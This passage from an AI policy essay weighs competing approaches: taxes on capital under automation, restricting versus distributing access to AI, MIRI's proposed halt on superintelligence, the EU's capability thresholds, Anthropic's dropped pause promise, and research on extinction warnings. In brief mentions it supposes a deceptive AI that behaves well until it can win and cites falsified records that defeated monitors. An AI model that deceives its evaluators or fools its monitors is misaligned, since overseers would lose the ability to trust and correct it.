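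Both sides can support such measures and still disagree about whether they are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor see audits as part of a system that finds faults and corrects them. MIRI would probably welcome the information from audits but doubt that anyone could correct a superintelligence's faults in time.

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2029 has no reason to oppose Kinder's wage insurance, but little reason to spend years getting it through a legislature.

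### Taxes on capital

The two approaches most clearly recommend opposite policies on capital taxes. Trammell argues that under full automation, governments can redistribute more easily than they can now, because they no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep what they earn. A tax on capital could then support everyone, and it would hardly reduce wages because there would be hardly any left.

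Albrecht replies that the same tax would hurt workers during the decades before that. He assumes that people save only if they earn a certain return after tax. If the government takes part of the return, they invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn more before tax. Owners end up with the same after-tax return as before, while workers have fewer machines to work with and earn less.

The invented economy that illustrated Albrecht's three scenarios shows the size of the effect. If savers want a 4% return after tax, and the government takes half of what capital earns after wear and obsolescence, capital has to earn 8% before tax. The last column assumes that machines can replace workers perfectly, that they lose 5% of their value each year, and that owners reinvest everything they keep.

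| Long-run effect of the tax | Historical pattern (σ = 0.5) | Easy substitution with a limit (σ = 2) | Full automation (σ infinite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 20% lower | 42% lower | grows 14% a year instead of 28% |
| Wage | 8% lower | 11% lower | unchanged |
| Revenue for each dollar of lost wages | $0.90 | $0.76 | no wages lost |

With σ at 0.5 or 2, workers are worse off even if the government gives them all the tax revenue. They lose more when σ is 2, because firms that can easily swap workers for machines also give up machines more readily when machines become expensive. This is Albrecht's strongest point against Trammell, since the easy substitution that makes inequality grow also makes the tax more harmful to workers, as long as firms still need workers.

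Under full automation, an hour of work adds the same amount to output however many machines there are, so the tax can't lower wages. If the economy starts with one unit of capital per worker, tax revenue per worker after twenty years is about three times the wage.

Albrecht thinks the tax would fail even then, because savers could avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it. In the example, this stops growth only if the government takes more than about 86% of the net return. Trammell concedes that the tax still has a large cost below that rate. Today a lower saving rate makes an economy somewhat poorer, but once capital drives growth, lower saving slows growth for as long as the tax lasts. After ten years in the example, the taxed economy has less than a third as much capital as the untaxed one.

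Albrecht's result also depends on the assumption that savers stop investing as soon as the return falls below 4%, which he calls a reasonable benchmark rather than a fact. If rich people keep saving for their heirs or for influence even at a lower return, they will pay more of the tax themselves. Existing machines also don't disappear when a tax begins, so workers could gain for some years before they lose.

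It may be too late to start once firms no longer need workers, though these arguments seem to favour waiting until then. Most capital moves between countries through new investment, which is a small part of the total when growth is slow. Trammell gives the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and all new investment goes to the other country, that country will have twice as much capital as the first in about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes one year. Robot factories also don't need skilled workers nearby, so they could go almost anywhere.

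Enforcement would get harder too. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. Such threats work on small economies, but under full automation, a tax haven that attracted most of the world's new capital might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

This is a good reason to build the institutions early but a weaker reason to collect a heavy tax early. Governments could agree now to share ownership records and set a low minimum rate that rises if the labour share falls below an agreed level. Investors would anticipate the increases, so even this plan would discourage some investment today, though probably less than a high rate would.

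The case for some other taxes depends less on which approach is right. A land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, and landlords can't move land abroad, but only about 5% of world income comes from natural resources, which limits what such a tax could raise. An inheritance tax discourages saving less than most taxes on capital, because about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had expected to live long enough to spend. A flat tax on consumption doesn't discourage saving if the rate never changes. Trammell still prefers to tax capital, partly because rich people might delay spending until a later government cut the rate, and partly because ownership itself brings power.

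### Control and distribution

Power is also central to the disagreement about who should have access to advanced AI. Barak describes a trade-off between control and distribution. Control means restricting the strongest models and the research behind them to governments and trusted companies. Distribution means giving the public access to strong models and more information about how governments and developers use them.

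Restricting access makes misuse harder, because a terrorist can't easily use a model that only a few organisations have. It may also help prevent a loss of control, since inspectors have fewer systems to watch. But whoever keeps access gains power over everyone else. A government's human employees can leak, resign or refuse when told to go after its opponents. Barak worries that AI employees would do none of these things, and that legislators, judges and journalists without strong AI of their own couldn't keep up.

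One of his stories shows how a restriction could lead to disaster. Job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack. The American government panics and bars new models from general release, so only AI companies and security agencies can use them. Rumours spread about what the secret models can do, and China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one country thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to attack first. The restriction keeps models away from terrorists, but it also removes the public scrutiny that might have calmed the two governments.

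MIRI's researchers also worry about concentrated power but reach the opposite conclusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that authoritarian governments could abuse the controls it proposes. It considers the present course more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Giving the public access to weaker models would do little about that. If no such system is coming, though, the restrictions themselves become one of the main ways AI could concentrate power.

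Barak wants to keep restrictions narrow and rely more on monitoring. He gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model. The officer might as well try if the worst the model can do is refuse, but trying is much more dangerous if it could expose the whole operation. To protect ordinary users' privacy, Barak would let only AI monitors read their conversations, under strict rules about what the monitors could report.

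This plan needs reliable monitors, and the falsified records in the Hugging Face incident show one way monitors could fail. Barak works for a company that sells access to its models, although his argument doesn't depend on that. He doesn't treat control and distribution as strict opposites. He was pleasantly surprised that the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence would make all AI research public and spread AI widely.

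### Two proposals to stop superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute has counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama.

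The statement starts from a single end state and does not specify the route to it. That helps explain its wide support, because people can sign without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive or how to enforce a ban. Its supporters also interpret it in different ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

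Scher and colleagues work out what enforcement would involve. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitored those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 H100s (common AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, stronger action to disrupt their projects.

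The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer could then train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself. So a limit on computing power would soon stop working unless the research stopped too.

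It is hard to say which research such a ban would cover. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later study of how inspectors could enforce one, does not settle the question. Barak points out that alignment work can be hard to tell apart from capabilities work. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured that few people could do the forbidden research, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

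Scher and colleagues also don't think governments could simply adapt, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, may be much cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a time. The halt could therefore last for decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on researchers solving alignment that quickly.

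The draft starts from superintelligence, but it relies on governments acting during the transition, while frontier AI still needs thousands of specialised chips and before AI can automate much of AI research. If they act later, inspectors would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. If METR is right about how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's work, the 2025 draft may already be too permissive to achieve its purpose.

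People who expect a slow transition would probably reject the full agreement but could support its early stages. Scher and colleagues admit that governments aren't yet willing to sign it, so they propose starting with transparency and measures to build trust between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor already support transparency, though they wouldn't want it to lead to a halt.

### Rules that depend on what a model can do

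The European Union lets companies build very capable models but gives them duties when they do. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer has to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply and covers four main dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

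Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 calculations. That is too few to trigger the extra duties by default under the European rules, but MIRI's draft agreement would make it illegal to train a new model with that many calculations.

The European rules mostly address dangers of the transition, such as criminals using today's models. They also cover loss of control, but they rely on developers to detect and fix the danger and on regulators to respond in time. Someone who thinks a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win has little reason to trust a rule that depends on testing.

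Several AI companies have safety policies that work similarly. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic's original policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Policies of this kind later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

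Capability thresholds suit transition modelling because they don't require anyone to predict when a danger will arrive. For example, safeguards apply once a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, whether that happens in 2026 or 2036. But the policy works only if the tests detect the ability and the company keeps its promise to apply the safeguards even when doing so is expensive.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

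Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

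If a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the careless one will soon have the most powerful models. Similarly, Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

However, a promise to pause matters most when competitors keep going, because a company loses much less by pausing if everyone else has stopped too. A promise that a company gives up because of competition therefore offers little protection when people need it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted any AI company's safety commitments.

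The criticism grew in November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and its newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Soares, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster, both signed, so people who agree that Anthropic broke its promises can still disagree about what it should have promised.

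Soares explained his own objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, posted as So8res). He isn't sure whether expecting to be safer than a competitor ever justifies building a technology that threatens everyone. But he thinks anyone who builds one for that reason has a duty to do everything possible to end the race.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that moved partly in that direction. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable. Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies and legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

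Amodei also wants the law to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is close to the promise Anthropic had dropped, except that it would bind every company. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. His proposals assume that the danger comes from moving too quickly through the transition, and that weeks or months of extra work can make a useful difference. MIRI thinks the work could take decades, so in its view a six-week delay changes almost nothing.

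### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Even compatible policies may compete for attention. AlgorithmWatch and other critics fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the research website Prolific.

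The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

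Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February, readers also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. The main sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in May, when readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale.

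Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% level, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the May result narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment found no such fall. The June participants also generally thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

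This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about politics. Someone can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a legislative committee with time for only one bill has to choose between them. The experiments didn't measure how legislators spend their time, what editors publish or which research gets funded. They also tested a few headlines in one sitting, not years of news coverage. In a summary from the University of Zurich, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

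Campaigners who worry about the end state may have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

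Some organisations have already joined forces on this basis. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping people in charge of AI. So do Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence. They can all support the declaration without agreeing on whether a bill on layoffs or a bill on superintelligence should come first.
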